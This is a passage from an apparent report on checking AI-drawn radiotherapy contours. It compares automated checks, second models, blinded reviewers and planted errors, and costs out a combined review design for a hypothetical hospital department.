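| Lymph node CTV | 78% | 3% | 96% | 41% |
| Lymph nodes beside the aorta | 68% | 5% | 95% | 54% |

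The check works best for kidneys and worst for lymph node regions, where reviewers need the most help. Real failures are rare, so false alarms would also be a bigger burden in practice than they appear in the table. If 12 contours in 1,000 are bad, a check with the strict bladder threshold would catch about 11 of them and raise 277 false alarms.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Radiation oncology residents made many of the bad contours deliberately, and the checking network had trained on 49 of the 87 scans, so its own contours on those scans were always acceptable.

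### Checking size, shape and dose

Knowledge-based checks compare a contour with what is normal for that organ, so they don't need a second contour. Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, built such a check for 42 organs, using carefully reviewed contours from 490 head and neck patients. It measures each contour's position, volume, shape, orientation and brightness on the scan. It also counts disconnected pieces and checks whether neighbouring organs overlap or leave gaps. The three versions of the check caught between 84% and 89% of the simulated errors in the final test and wrongly flagged 8% to 11% of good contours. With only 37 simulated errors in that test, the differences between versions mean little.

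A border that is off by 5 mm may leave an organ's size and shape well within the normal range, so this kind of check seems better suited to gross errors. It would probably also flag some patients whose contours are correct but whose anatomy is unusual. These false alarms would be useful, because most of the gross failures that Temple and Rowbottom found were in unusual patients.

Even simpler checks can catch some errors. In the Houston test, every physicist in the final round approved a target with ten missing slices. Nealon and colleagues plan to emphasise in training that the approval step is a check, but software can find such a gap by counting slices. In *Automated Quality Assurance for Diagnosis of Common Contouring Errors in Radiotherapy Structure*, Yang, Yang and colleagues tested simple rules on 220 cases. The software took 3 minutes, compared with 27 for manual review. More than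 98% of its warnings about missing slices, holes, stray pixels and empty structures were right, but only 9% of its warnings about overlaps and 6% of those about abnormal volumes were. Three of the researchers work for a technology company, MedMind.

Dose-based triage tries to select the contours where an error would matter. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* (Poel, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a second model for 17 organs in and around the brain. One network redraws each organ for comparison. Another predicts the dose, and the system checks how much that dose would change if the contour were slightly larger or smaller. The system flags a contour if the combined score from the two checks is too high. It gives no reason for the flag, because the researchers feared that an explanation might be wrong and bias the reviewer.

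The researchers altered correct contours by hand to create realistic errors, then tested the system on 507 contours from 30 patients. It flagged 173 of the 180 they considered critical and let staff skip just under 40% of all contours. Seven of the skipped contours, about 4%, were critical. This rate may be acceptable if a person still glances at the skipped contours, but it would be hard to defend if nobody did.

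Most of these systems trade missed errors against false alarms. ASTRO's *Advances in Automated Quality Assurance* describes a check that caught 91% of contour violations in TOPGEAR, a stomach cancer trial, with a false-positive rate of 39%. The check could halve the number of manual reviews. In *Streamlining the Verification of Radiotherapy Contours by Identifying Clinically Relevant Subsections*, a dose-based method flagged only 12 contours, ten of them brainstems. Two physicists checked the flagged places and found one contour with an average error of 1.75 mm. The method can therefore find a real error with little work, but the study doesn't show how many errors it missed.

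### Why two models can fail together

A second model is only an independent check if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 have unusual anatomy, and neither model was trained on many patients like them. The first model fails on 10 of the 50 and the second on 25, and neither fails on anyone else. Their overall failure rates are 1% and 2.5%, so if their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about one patient in 4,000. But because the second model fails on half of the unusual patients, it would fail on about 5 of the 10 that the first got wrong, so both would fail on about one patient in 200.

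Rhee and colleagues argue that two models that fail on the same patient are unlikely to fail in the same way, so their contours would still differ. This seems right for gross failures. If one network includes a metal plate in the jaw and the other leaves out half the bone, comparing their contours will reveal a problem.

A second network is a less convincing check for systematic errors. If both networks were trained on contours from hospitals that end the rectum contour 1 cm too low, their contours will match but both be wrong. The same will happen if both networks lack the same information. A second network given only the CT scan can't account for cancer that another scan showed in the lymph nodes along the aorta, and it will contour an outdated scan if somebody selects one.

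Using a different vendor doesn't guarantee independence, because the two products may have learned from similar patients and the same guidelines. The problem is much worse with uncertainty maps. In the Swedish study, each of the ten networks was trained without a different tenth of the patients, so any two shared about 89% of their training cases. If all ten learned the same mistake, the map would show it in blue, the color for low uncertainty.

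Before buying a second model, a department could run both models on scans where the first is known to have failed and count how often the second fails too. It would learn more from that count than from the second model's average accuracy.

### Drawing before seeing the draft

A reviewer who decides where the border is before seeing the draft can compare the draft with her own judgment. For a prostate patient, she might draw the front wall of the rectum on three slices while the software hides the AI contour. The software then shows both lines and prompts her to resolve any difference over 3 mm. This might take five to ten minutes for the organs beside the target, much less than contouring the whole patient.

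No study seems to have tested having clinicians draw provisional contours before they see the AI's. The closest evidence comes from *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers immediately, and the others had to record provisional answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and requiring a provisional answer didn't lengthen the task.

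However, the radiologists agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their provisional answers. The AI was more accurate than they were, so some of this independence was reluctance to change their minds, since people can anchor on their own first answer as well as on a machine's. Drawing first would probably help the Iranian oncologists, who contoured the prostate better than their software did, but it could make the final contours worse for the junior oncologists in Bangladesh.

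A reviewer's earlier judgment may also need to be recent. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had made their own estimates two weeks before, but still moved about halfway to the AI's estimates.

A second reader who contours without seeing the draft gives stronger protection, because the draft can't anchor her. Even one such reader adds information that pooling the 13 Essen physicians' contours could not. Her work takes about as long as contouring by hand, which took a median of 55 minutes per patient in the Norwegian head and neck study. Researchers often use blinded contours like these as references, but nobody seems to have tested them as a routine safeguard.

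A department could afford them for a small random sample, which would also let it measure how far its own reviewers follow the draft:

pull = (edited position − unaided position) ÷ (draft position − unaided position).

If the blinded reader puts a border at 0 mm, the draft puts it at 6 mm and the reviewer approves it at 4 mm, the pull is 4/6, or 0.67. Random error in the unaided contour makes this figure too high on average, so some scans in the sample need two unaided contours to correct for it. A strong pull doesn't show which contour was right, so somebody has to examine the largest differences.

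### Planted errors and feedback

Researchers have planted errors in contours to measure review, in OSAIRIS and in Houston, but have not tested whether this improves it. Planting errors regularly might help reviewers stay alert, because it makes errors more common and so might weaken the low-prevalence effect.

When a draft contains a planted error, the software must restore the original draft as soon as the reviewer approves the contour, and must keep the case from going to planning until it has. Otherwise the test could harm a patient. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. If they are all crude, reviewers will learn to spot only the tests.

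Feedback can change behaviour quickly, as it did with the radiographer in Cyprus, but what it measures matters. Reviewers who are told how much they edit can improve their figures by making pointless edits, so it is better to tell them which planted errors they missed, since they can improve on that only by catching more. Giving feedback on every sound draft may also be unwise. The low-prevalence effect was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every image, and constant confirmation that drafts are fine could teach reviewers to expect no errors.

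### A combined design for one department

An invented department treats 2,000 patients a year and has ten reviewers, who each handle 200. At present they spend 15 minutes on every patient, or 500 hours a year in total. The department could divide the work like this:

| Work | Cases per year | Minutes per case | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every contour for higher-risk patients | 600 | 20 | 200 |
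| Full review of the target and nearby organs, quick look at the rest | 1,400 | 10 | 233 |
| Second look at contours that software flags after review | 400 | 3 | 20 |
| Another reviewer checks every contour in a random 10% of the lower-risk patients | 140 | 20 | 47 |
| Reviewer draws key slices before seeing the draft | 100 | 8 | 13 |
| Someone who hasn't seen the draft contours the patient | 40 | 55 | 37 |
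| Planted errors | 200 | 4 | 13 |
| **Total** | | | **563** |

The higher-risk patients would include children and anyone with metal implants, previous surgery in the area, an unusual position on the scanner or a type of scan the software rarely processes. Singling them out follows the argument for targeted inspection, except that a person still looks at everything. The software checks would combine simple rules, such as counting slices, with a second model, and would run after the reviewer had finished.

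The random 10% tests whether the quick look is safe. If the department found two or more serious errors among the 140 patients, it would return the affected organs to full review. The chance of finding that many is about 3% if the true rate is one patient in 500, and 77% if it is one in 50. The 40 blinded contours are also necessary, because seeing an approved contour may anchor the colleague who checks it.

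Each reviewer would get about 20 planted errors a year, one in every ten patients, all large enough to harm the treatment plan. To get credit for correcting an error, the reviewer would have to move the border to within 3 mm of the right place or restore the missing part. The department might accept a miss rate of 20%, close to the result for prostate contours in the OSAIRIS experiment, and act when someone misses eight or more of the 20. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 20% would miss that many by chance about 3% of the time. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 50% would do so 87% of the time, and Ben, at 70%, almost always would.

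The department would first check that reviewer's workload and which errors got through, then have a colleague recheck some of the reviewer's recent cases. If the ten reviewers together missed 55 or more of the 200, chance would be unlikely to explain it, and the department would suspend quick looks until it found the cause.

The whole design takes 63 more hours a year than the current system, an increase of about 13%. Nobody has tested this combination, and I'm least confident about the assumption that 10 minutes is enough for each lower-risk patient. If each of them needed 13 minutes, the increase would be 133 hours a year instead of 63.

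A small hospital would struggle to collect enough data. If it had three reviewers and 300 patients a year, and planted an error in every tenth case, each reviewer would see only ten planted errors a year. The hospital could plant errors more often, or several hospitals could share a set of faulty contours from past patients and pool their results. The pooled results would show which kinds of error reviewers tend to miss, but each hospital would still need several years to judge an individual reviewer fairly.
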